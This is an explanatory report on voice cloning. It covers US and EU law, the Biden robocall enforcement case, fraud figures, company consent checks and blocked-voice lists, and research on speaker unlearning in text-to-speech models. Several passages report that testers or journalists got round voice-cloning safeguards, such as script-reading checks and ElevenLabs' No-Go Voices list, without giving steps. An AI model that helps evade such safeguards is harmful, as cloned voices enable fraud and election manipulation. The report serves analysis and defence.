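The committee's text of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives every individual the right to decide who may use a digital replica of their voice. A replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that individual, so the bill does not cover human impersonators. The bill does not prohibit making a clone in private, but anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public is liable if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out.

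The manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee adopted, also exempts from liability any purely coincidental resemblance to a person who has no public recognition or whose voice has no commercial value. A company that accidentally produced a well-known actor's voice could not use this exemption, though the actor would still have to prove that the company had the required knowledge.

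People can license the right but cannot sell it outright while they are alive, and creditors cannot take it from them in bankruptcy. A licence granted by a living adult lasts at most ten years and needs that person's signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for a minor lasts at most five years, ends when the minor turns 18 and needs a court's approval. Collective agreements that address replicas can set different terms.

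The ten-year limit on licences is weaker than it looks, because recordings made under a licence can stay in use after it expires. A publisher could keep selling an audiobook that a licensed clone narrated in the ninth year, but would need a new licence to have the clone narrate another after the tenth.

The right lasts for ten years after the person's death. Heirs can renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they show that authorised public use has continued.

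**Tools.** The bill prohibits a product if its main design purpose is to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if its maker promotes it for that purpose. It expressly shields the makers of all other tools from liability for the replicas that their users publish. A website that sells unauthorised models of named singers would be liable, but the developer of a general zero-shot model would not, even if thousands of people misused it. The bill therefore gives such a developer no reason to block the model from cloning particular people's voices.

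**Removal.** A person whose voice has been cloned can send a notice to a website's registered agent. To keep its protection from liability, the site must then remove the material as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours or days. The person can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify who posted the material, and the clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order.

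Sites built around users' uploads must also stop the same material from being uploaded again. They do this with a digital fingerprint, an identifier calculated from the file. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash, a short string that is the same for identical files but changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so a copy that a website has compressed again no longer matches. Sites may choose fingerprints that tolerate such changes, as long as those fingerprints are "effectively certain" not to match different material.

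The fingerprinting duty covers only copies that users upload after the site has processed the notice, so if a fake clip of a politician is already on a thousand accounts, someone has to identify those copies one by one. A fingerprint also matches a particular recording, not a voice. If someone clones the voice again to say a new sentence, which takes seconds, the victim has to find the new recording and send another notice.

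**Damages.** Plaintiffs can recover their actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that is larger:

| Defendant | For each work containing a replica | For each unlawful cloning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Company other than an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 | $25,000 |
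| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

Winning plaintiffs also recover reasonable lawyers' fees, and courts can add punitive damages for wilful violations. For people whose voices have no market value, the fees and fixed sums may matter more than the right itself, because they could make a small claim worth a lawyer's time.

**State law.** The bill would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except for claims under digital-replica law that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's law, both California laws, the *Midler* rule and New York's sections 50 and 51 were all in force by then. New York's amendments came in December 2025, so the bill would displace them where they concern expressive works. Companies would thus face a new federal rule on top of the most important state ones. The technology trade group NetChoice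 fairly objects that the bill fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised.

### The free-speech dispute

Performers and record labels argue that people should decide who uses their voice, and that they need a remedy that works everywhere. An open letter from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supporting the NO FAKES Act has more than 16,000 signatures, according to Roll Call, and TikTok and YouTube also back the bill. The record labels' association welcomed the committee's vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (RIAA, 2026). Labels have their own interest in the bill, which would let them sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract. The practical case is still strong, because a voice actor who finds a clone online today has suing as the main option, while the bill would let the actor request its removal with a signed notice.

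The bill's opponents include civil-liberties groups from across the political spectrum. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026) sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which signed a joint letter against the bill with the American Civil Liberties Union and others. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the bill a "sweeping licensing regime" that covers much lawful speech.

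**Satire and news.** Cruz asked whether the bill might cover *The Onion*'s jokes or the AI videos that President Trump shares. The committee's text excludes bona fide commentary, criticism, satire and parody if the use is "consistent with the public interest", a phrase that courts would have to interpret. It also excludes news reports in which the replica is the subject or materially relevant, so a broadcaster could play a fake clip to expose it. A documentary may use a replica to portray someone, even with some fictional elements, unless it gives the false impression that the person took part. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit material.

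In court, these exclusions would protect most honest satirists. The harder problem is what happens before anyone gets to court.

**Over-removal.** Under the bill, a platform owes nothing for removing a parody, but it owes damages and the plaintiff's legal fees if it leaves up a clip that turns out to be unlawful. EFF says that platforms will therefore remove clips before checking them, and that a wrong guess could cost $750,000. That figure overstates the risk for a platform with a proper removal system, whose fixed damages are $25,000 per work. But EFF is right that the bill fails to protect a platform's judgement about satire. The bill limits a platform to actual damages if it reasonably believes that a clip is not a replica, for instance because it seems to be a genuine recording, but not if it reasonably believes that a replica is satire.

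The committee's text discourages false notices. The sender must state a good-faith belief that none of the exclusions applies, and a false statement costs at least $25,000. A sender who fails to consider the exclusions in good faith is treated as having knowingly made a false statement, a demanding standard for a celebrity's agent who sends notices in bulk.

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* points out that uploaders can also contest a removal, which earlier drafts gave them no formal way to do. A complainant can request a removal with an electronic signature, but an uploader who contests it must sign on paper in front of a notary, give an address and agree to be sued in a US federal court. The platform passes those details to the complainant, which will deter anyone who mocks powerful people anonymously. It must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the clip, so a parody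 removed two weeks before an election would not return in time, and it may choose not to restore the clip at all. US copyright law has a similar procedure but accepts electronic signatures from both sides.

Congress could let uploaders sign electronically and extend the protection for reasonable mistakes to judgements about satire and news. These changes would address much of this objection without weakening the right.

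The committee's text of the NO FAKES Act gives platforms no duty to look for replicas, except as its removal rules require. Those rules require some checking, because a site cannot block re-uploads of known recordings without comparing new files against its list of fingerprints. Platforms do not have to analyse every upload to work out whose voice it contains. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) described a broader duty than the text contains, reporting that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses.

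**Loss of control.** In its letter, the EFF also warns that people can lose a right if they can license it, and gives the example of "an ordinary person who clicks through a platform's terms of service". The ten-year limit and the need for a specific description reduce that risk. The committee also removed the original bill's option for a representative to sign for a living adult. But it did not require advice from a lawyer or a union, which California requires in some cases, and US law often treats a click as a signature. Carefully drafted terms might still give a platform rights to a user's voice for ten years.

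### Denmark and the European Union

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amendments to the Copyright Act that were similar to the NO FAKES Act. They would let anyone object when others share a realistic digital imitation of their voice or appearance without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation was seriously harmful misinformation. The proposed starting date was 31 March 2026, but a Danish claim would depend on whether parliament had since passed the amendments, and in what form.

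Article 50 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a system that generates synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A business or public body that uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for obviously artistic or satirical works. Individuals acting for purely personal reasons do not have to disclose this. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the marking.

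The duty to mark extends to open-weight models, which the AI Act exempts from many of its other rules, though whether a mark survives once users control the model is a technical question. But Article 50 gives nobody the right to refuse to be cloned. A company that clones an actor's voice and labels the result correctly has met its duties under the article, even if the actor objects. The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, expressly rules out a label or disclaimer as a defence.

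The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes closer to giving individuals a veto. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a speaker embedding that a company can link to that person. Under Article 17, people can demand that a company erase such data, for example because they have withdrawn the consent the company relied on or because the company obtained the data unlawfully. The company must normally respond within a month, and it can refuse if it needs the data for free expression or to defend a legal claim. The person does not have to be famous or prove a loss. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

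Erasure suits a hosted service that has stored someone's reference clip or a finished clone of their voice. It is much less useful against a model's general ability to imitate voices. Zero-shot models barely depend on having trained on the person, so a developer could delete every recording of someone and still offer a system that copies their voice from a new clip. The person could argue that the weights themselves contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether they do has to be decided model by model. Even a successful demand would bind only the organisation that received it, not people who had already downloaded the model.

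## Does the law reach scammers, tool makers and ordinary victims?

US law already prohibits fraud, whatever voice the fraudster uses. A new right over voices therefore matters less to the victim of a scam call than whether anyone can find the caller and recover the money. Official figures give only a rough idea of how often that happens, because they combine cloned voices with other kinds of deception.

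### What the fraud figures count

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, counts all imposter scams together. People reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, and reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020 (FTC, 2026). Many of these scams don't involve a voice. An FTC consumer notice (2026) links part of a 40% rise in reports of government imposters to fake text messages about unpaid road tolls.

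The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, comes closer to a figure for cloned voices. It lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the losses reported to the centre. Cloned voices can appear in several of its categories:

- Investment scams with a reported AI element cost victims $632 million. Some used the faked voices of celebrities or executives, but many used AI only to write messages.
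- Businesses lost $30 million to AI-assisted payment fraud, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier, sometimes with a cloned voice.
- "Distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost just over $5 million.

Only the distress category centres on voice cloning, and it makes up less than 1% of the AI-related losses. The true amount is probably higher, because many victims never complain and a grandparent who heard someone crying on a bad line can't tell whether software or an actor produced the voice. But some people may blame AI for an ordinary imposter. The data cannot show whether voice-cloning fraud is growing or whether any law has reduced it, because they include only one year of AI figures and no separate count of clones.

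### The New Hampshire robocall

One case shows in detail what enforcement can do. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes what happened. On Saturday 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI tools. A little over an hour later, the magician sent back two recordings in a voice like President Biden's, made with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid $150 for them. On Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to voters in the state with a message urging Democrats to "save your vote for the November election".

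Kramer had the calls falsely display the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. He told the magician that this made the calls untraceable, but an industry group that traces illegal calls followed them back to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle them. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership, and identified Kramer as the client. Investigators had his name within about 17 days. The security company Pindrop worked out from the recording that ElevenLabs' software had produced the voice, but nobody could tell from the sound who had ordered it.

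Kramer was much harder to punish than to find. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The offence was sending a false number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, and the cloned voice served as evidence of that intent.

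Kramer refused to pay, and so far he may not have to. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins in a case where the defendant can have a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029. No interest builds up in the meantime.

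Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a state jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that his defence was that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. His lawyers also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. Because the defence relied heavily on the unusual circumstances of that primary, the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat the cloning of a candidate's voice in an ordinary election.

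Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, also sued. Kramer never appeared in court, and in November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculates this as $500 under the federal robocall statute plus $2,000 under state election law, with both amounts tripled because he had acted knowingly. None of the three had believed the call, and all of them voted. The court also banned Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He told a reporter that he would not pay the voters either, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

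The carrier, Lingo, told Fortune (2024) that it had played no part in producing the calls and had followed all the rules. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and in August 2024 Lingo paid $1 million to settle. It also agreed to check more carefully who its customers are and where their calls come from, and to follow strict procedures before vouching for a caller's number. The voters settled with Life and Voice Broadcasting in 2025 and did not sue ElevenLabs.

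### The federal rules on AI calls and impersonation

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The ruling confirmed that robocallers who use an AI voice generally need prior consent from the people they call, but it did not ban voice cloning. Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

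That consent has to come from the person who answers the phone. If a company uses an actor's cloned voice to call customers who have agreed to it, the actor has to rely on another law to object.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute over faxed advertisements, that trial judges must interpret the Act for themselves and are not bound by the FCC's reading. The New Hampshire court still applied the Act to the Biden clone later that year. Further federal rules look less likely. The FCC was developing some when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, but according to Insurance Journal it has since shown signs of loosening regulation.

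The FTC's Impersonation Rule, also from 2024, forbids posing as a business or government agency, but not as a victim's grandchild. It lets the FTC ask a federal court for refunds and penalties. In February 2024 the FTC proposed expanding the rule to cover impersonation of private individuals and to make suppliers liable if they had reason to know that customers would use their products for impersonation. But in June 2026 the FTC still described the rule as a tool against government and business impersonators. Those impersonators accounted for about $1.9 billion of the $3.5 billion in reported imposter losses, so the rule does not cover the other $1.6 billion or so.

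The FTC has brought a dozen actions under the rule and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, equal to about 2% of the imposter losses reported in 2025 alone. The FTC lists sellers of tax help, health insurance and debt relief among the defendants, and does not describe any of them as using cloned voices. In October 2026 a court entered a $106.8 million judgment against a debt-relief operation, according to *Court Permanently Shuts Down Debt Relief Scheme That Impersonated Banks* (2026), but victims will get only what the FTC can collect.

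### Why a family scam rarely reaches court

A person who clones someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money commits wire fraud, a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. The obstacles to prosecution are mostly practical.

**Anonymity.** Investigators found Kramer because a commercial firm had placed thousands of calls for a client it knew. A scammer who makes one call to each family leaves far less evidence. Even a successful trace leads only to a phone account, which may be in a false name.

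**Foreign defendants.** The FBI says its joint operations with police in India, where many fraudulent call centres operate, led to about 175 arrests in 2025. That year it received more than 80,000 complaints about the two main kinds of call-centre fraud, with losses above $2.9 billion. Cooperation works best when many complaints point to one group. In December 2025 Indian police arrested six people whose network had defrauded more than 600 Americans, after complaints to the FBI had linked it to $48.7 million in losses. A single family's loss is unlikely to prompt such an operation.

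Prosecutors can act on a large scale. Independent Voter News' *DOJ Announces Largest Fraud Crackdown in US History* (2026) reports that a Justice Department campaign against scams of all kinds involved more than 800 defendants. A family's chance of benefiting from such a campaign depends on whether the scammer who called them belongs to a group that investigators have already found.

Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and a family that lost a few thousand dollars could easily spend more than that finding and suing the caller. The person whose voice the scammer copied has an even weaker financial case, because an ordinary voice has almost no market value. The robocall statute does not help that person, since it compensates whoever received the call.

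Fixed damages are more useful when one defendant has harmed many people. At $500 each, Kramer's 9,581 calls would come to about $4.8 million, enough to interest a lawyer if the defendant could pay. A grandparent who received one call would get $500, or $1,500 at most.

**Speed.** Kramer's calls ended by 7:12 on Sunday evening. The FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls 16 days later, two weeks after the primary. The voters sued in March 2024. They also requested a preliminary injunction, an order meant to prevent harm while a case continues, but the court did not rule on the request until March 2025. It refused, according to a list of filings from Free Speech For People, which represented the voters.

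Banks can act much sooner. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. Nobody has to prove that the voice was a clone, which is a big advantage. In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, the share was about half. But the team handled fewer than one in 250 of the complaints to the FBI's centre, and it cannot freeze cash handed to a courier.

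### When a tool maker is responsible

A company runs the greatest legal risk when it supplies the imitated voice itself, as the actors accuse Lovo of doing. The audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett brought a similar suit against ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court in August 2024 (*Vacker v. ElevenLabs*), alleging that it had used their recordings to create two of its stock voices, Bella and Adam. The parties settled, so the case set no precedent on whether a company owes narrators anything for such voices.

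A company that makes a general-purpose tool is harder to hold responsible for what its customers do with it. Under ordinary US principles, a person who helps someone else commit a wrong is liable only if the help was knowing and substantial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to social media companies whose services a terrorist group had used, and held that offering the group the same service as everyone else was not enough. A cloning company could make the same argument if a scammer used its product. That defence would be weaker if the company had ignored repeated complaints about an account or had promoted its product for unauthorised imitation. The tool provisions in Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES Act also apply most clearly to that kind of promotion.

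A victim could instead sue the company for negligence for cloning any voice without asking whose it was. After the Biden call, a cloning company would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen such misuse. The victim would still have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty of care to someone who had never used its service.

**Platform immunity.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services another defence by stopping courts from treating them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It often protects a platform on which a user posts a fake clip. It is less likely to protect the service that generated the clip, because the immunity does not cover a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. The service's model produces the sound that deceives the listener, which weakens any argument that the user created the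 clip by choosing the voice and writing the words.

Section 230's immunity does not extend to intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, so platforms can use the immunity against state publicity claims in California and other western states. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled the other way in 2021 and allowed the newsreader Karen Hepp to sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. A celebrity whose cloned voice appears in a fake advertisement may therefore have a good claim against the platform in Pennsylvania but not in California.

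Platforms may also lose the immunity if they help make the advertisement. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest continue a suit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. The judge declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 at that stage because Meta's advertising software might have contributed to the advertisements' content.

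**Open-weight models.** A developer that publishes a model's weights has no user accounts to close and no record of whose voices people clone. A victim would struggle to prove that the developer knew about a particular scam, or even that the scammer used that model. A court order to stop distributing the weights would not affect copies people have already downloaded. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini disclaims liability to the software's users. It cannot bind a scam victim who never agreed to it, but the victim would still need a legal basis to sue the developer.

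If courts made only hosted services liable, some scammers would probably move to downloaded models, but some kinds of enforcement would still work. Investigators traced Kramer through phone companies, and they could have done the same even if the magician had cloned Biden's voice on a home computer.

### Has enforcement changed what companies do?

The law does not have to catch every scammer if it makes the businesses that scammers depend on more careful. Kramer used a cloning service, a calling firm and a carrier, any of which could have refused him.

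The best evidence that this approach works comes from the case of the carrier, Lingo. When the FCC ordered Lingo to stop, it also told all other US phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. A carrier cannot stay in business if nobody will connect its calls, so this was a stronger and quicker threat than a fine that might take years to collect. Lingo's settlement then required it to check its customers more closely, which could stop the next illegal caller before any calls reach the public.

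Banks offer a second example. In March 2025 the FBI had an account frozen after a Missouri home buyer sent it more than $1.3 million. The next month, fraudsters tricked an Oregon city government into sending over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. Neither case involved a reported voice clone, but the same warning would protect someone tricked into paying by a cloned voice.

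The evidence about cloning companies is weaker. Some services now check for consent before they clone a voice, and OpenAI withdrew the voice that Scarlett Johansson objected to. These companies may be protecting their reputations as much as responding to the law.

There is no sign yet that fraud has fallen as a result. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million, although the FCC's ruling and the FTC's rule were in place by then. Losses might have risen faster without them, and few of these complaints mentioned AI. The effect would be easier to measure if complaint forms included a question about whether the caller imitated someone the victim knew. Investigators could then compare those calls across carriers, before and after each tightened its checks.

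## How can a model or service be made to refuse one person's voice?

A hosted voice-cloning service can ask customers for proof of consent or refuse voices on a list. People who run a downloaded model can skip such checks, so researchers have also tried to change how the model itself responds to a particular voice.

### Consent checks

The simplest check is a box the user ticks to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. The declaration may help in a later lawsuit, but it does not stop anyone willing to lie.

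In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined leading products from six companies in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and concluded that four had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Its investigators used existing audio of a colleague, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the investigators easily got round this. Descript had the best safeguard, requiring the user to record a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without a clone from another service. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

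A test with one person's voice can show that a barrier is missing, but it can't measure how often an existing barrier works. The result does, however, agree with a 2024 finding by the news outlet Proof that eight cloning platforms had few safeguards, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

A stronger check makes the speaker take part. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes one that the company is introducing for developers who build on its software:

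1. Speechify issues a phrase that is valid only once.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud and records it.
3. Software transcribes the recording and compares the words with the phrase.
4. Software compares the voice in the recording with the voice in the reference clip.
5. Speechify keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

The service creates a clone only if both comparisons succeed. Comparing the words rules out old recordings, which won't contain the new phrase. Comparing the voices catches users who read the phrase themselves but upload a clip of someone else.

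Requiring the speaker to read a phrase aloud may not stop someone who already has a good clone made elsewhere, because the clone can read any phrase. The check can still stop people who would turn to a hosted service for their first clone. It also excludes people who have lost the ability to speak, and helping them is one of the most valuable uses of cloning. A service that wants to help them needs another way to establish consent.

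Providers have made uneven progress since 2025. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares the uploaded sample with a live reading of a newly generated script. But the company's *Safety* mentions technological verification only as a condition for its Professional Voice Cloning tool, so its quicker kind of clone may not require it.

Speechify's record is also mixed. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes tests of Speechify Studio, a consumer product. Studio asked users to read a script but accepted audio that did not match it. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Joe Biden, and used the Biden clone to repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. The complaint is advocacy, but anyone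 with an account could check this result.

The complaint and Speechify's description of its new check concern different products, so they do not contradict each other. Even for developers, the new check is not yet universal, because some older connections to the software still accept a name and an email address as consent. Speechify has promised to switch these off but has not given a date. Repeating the Consumer Reports test on the remaining products would show how far companies have kept such promises.

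Developers of open models can add a consent check too. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers sample code for a "voice consent gate". The code helps well-meaning developers, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the gate out.

### Blocked-voice lists

A service can also refuse to clone particular people, whatever the user declares. ElevenLabs introduced a list of such people, called No-Go Voices, after the Biden robocall. It keeps the workings private, but a standard way to enforce such a list is to compare speaker embeddings. The service computes an embedding for each person on the list and for every clip that a user uploads. It then calculates the speaker similarity (SIM) between the clip and each listed person, and refuses the clip if any score exceeds a threshold.

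The threshold has to allow for differences between recordings of the same person. Among the real recordings that Kim and colleagues compared, a quarter of the same-speaker pairs scored below 0.57. A threshold of 0.57 would therefore miss about a quarter of comparable clips of listed people. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also refuse more clips of other people who sound similar.

Wrong refusals become more common as the list grows, because the service compares each clip with more people. If a clip of someone not on the list has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching any given person on it, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, for a list of 500 people and about 63% for a list of 10,000. The service could raise the threshold for a match, but it would then miss more clips of the people it meant to protect.

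A service could ease this problem by responding to a match with a live consent check instead of a refusal. A politician and a user who merely sounds like them could then each prove that the voice is their own.

ElevenLabs has kept its list of blocked voices short enough to avoid the worst of this problem. According to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*, the list covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, and the company adds more as new elections approach. The list therefore does not protect little-known voice actors or ordinary people.

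It is hard to tell how well ElevenLabs' list protects even famous people. Soon after the list appeared, 404 Media found that users could get past it, as reported in *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. ElevenLabs has since expanded the list. On its safety page, the company acknowledges that safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but it gives no figures for either.

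ElevenLabs also collects contact and payment details from everyone who clones a voice, and says it can trace generated audio back to an account. These measures help investigators more than they help the person whose voice has already been cloned. Speechify required only an email address to open an account, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

### Why deleting the recordings does not work

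Speaker unlearning retrains the weights of a text-to-speech model to try to stop it from imitating a particular person's voice. A forget speaker is a person the model must stop imitating, and a retain speaker is one it should still be able to imitate.

The idea comes from machine unlearning, which began as a way to remove the influence of particular training data. The usual standard of success is a model retrained from scratch without that data, but this is the wrong standard for voice cloning. When Kim and colleagues retrained a model without the recordings of ten speakers, it still imitated them almost as well as the original did. Training the original model further on everyone else worked little better, lowering the similarity of its imitations to their voices only from 0.708 to 0.675. The ten speakers averaged about 20 minutes of audio each, in a collection of some 50,000 hours from about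 7,000 people. The model had learned to imitate voices in general from all the others, which is also why a GDPR erasure request does little to prevent cloning.

A successful method therefore has to train the model to read the text clearly but in a different voice whenever the reference clip comes from someone it is supposed to forget. The model must in effect recognise these speakers, and the developer needs recordings of them to train it. "Unlearning" is a slightly misleading name, because the model learns a new behaviour that is closer to a refusal.

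Kim and colleagues first tried two existing methods that push the model away from its old behaviour without giving it a new one to copy. Negative gradient reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at reproducing the forget speakers, but it also made the model worse at imitating everyone else. The other method trains the model to produce different output from the original model's when given a forget speaker's clip, and the same output when given anyone else's. Similarity to the forget speakers fell to 0.179, but only because the model had mostly stopped producing intelligible speech for them, with a word error rate (WER) of 47.2%.

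### Giving the model another voice to copy

Kim and colleagues devised methods that supply a replacement voice, and tested them on VoiceBox, a text-to-speech design from Meta that generates speech by filling gaps. During training, the model receives the text and a recording with a stretch blanked out, and learns to reconstruct that stretch from the sound around it. To clone a voice, the operator supplies a reference clip and leaves a gap for the new words.

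VoiceBox fills the gap by starting with random noise and changing it in small steps until it becomes speech. At each step, the network predicts the direction of the change. Its training error, or loss, is the squared difference between that prediction and the direction that leads to the real recording.

**Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU)** uses another person's real recording as the replacement:

1. Take a recording of a forget speaker and a recording of a randomly chosen retain speaker, each with its text.
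2. Join the two recordings end to end, and join the texts in the same order.
3. Blank out the whole of the retain speaker's part.
4. Train the model to fill the gap with what the retain speaker really said.

The model learns to follow the voice of a speaker it should forget with someone else's. But the gap it has to fill always has sound on only one side, whereas VoiceBox normally uses the sound on both sides. Putting the gap in the middle would not help, because the model would then learn to join speech from two people with different rhythms and speeds.

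**Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU)** avoids the join by having the original model generate the replacement:

1. Make two copies of the original model. One, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, will become the altered model.
2. Take a forget speaker's recording and its text, and give the teacher only the text. Without a reference clip, the teacher reads it in a voice that depends on the random noise it started from.
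3. Give the student the same text together with the forget speaker's voice, and train it to produce the teacher's version.
4. Alongside this, continue ordinary training on retain speakers so that the student can still imitate them.

The goal is for the student θ⁻, when given a forget speaker's clip x and a text y, to produce roughly what the teacher θ would produce from the text alone, that is, θ⁻(x, y) ≈ θ(y). The teacher's version also has the same words and timing as the original recording, unlike a real recording of a random person.

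The total loss combines the errors on the two groups:

L = λ × L_retain + (1 − λ) × L_forget, with λ = 0.2

An error on a forget speaker therefore counts four times as much as an equal error on a retain speaker. Forget speakers supplied only about a fifth of the training samples, so the extra weight helped balance the two aims. Similarity to the forget speakers dropped within the first tenth of training. Similarity to the retain speakers also dropped early, and the rest of training went largely into recovering it.

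The table gives each method's results with ten forget speakers. The retain scores come from people whose recordings were used in neither the original training nor the unlearning.

| Method | SIM, forget speakers (lower is better) | SIM, retain speakers (higher is better) | WER, forget speakers | WER, retain speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retraining without the forget speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
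| Further training on everyone else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Rewarding different output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Only TGU did well on both counts, cutting similarity to the forget speakers to 0.169 while similarity to retain speakers fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Real recordings of different people had an average similarity of 0.09, and three-quarters of those pairs scored below 0.17. The altered model's output was therefore about as dissimilar to the forget speaker as a different person's voice, though a little more similar than most.

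Twenty-five listeners without expert training reached the same conclusion. On a five-point scale of similarity to the reference clip, they gave the original model's clones of forget speakers 4.44 and TGU's output 1.28. For retain speakers, TGU scored 4.67, slightly above the original model's 4.47. TGU lowered sound quality somewhat, mainly for forget speakers, where a small loss hardly matters because the aim is to refuse the voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference from the original model, listeners rated TGU's speech at −0.45 for forget speakers and −0.02 for retain speakers.

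### Is the replacement voice random?

A forget speaker's voice may still be recoverable even when the similarity score is low. If the model always disguised the voice in the same way, for example by changing the pitch, someone could reverse the change. Kim and colleagues therefore wanted the replacement voice to vary, and devised a measure called spk-ZRF (speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting) to test whether it did.

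For each test sentence, the researchers generate speech twice, once from the altered model with a forget speaker's clip and once from the original model with no clip, which produces a random voice. They compute a speaker embedding for each result and convert it into positive numbers that add up to 1. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the two sets of numbers over all the sentences. The closer it is to 1, the more the altered model's voices resemble the random ones.

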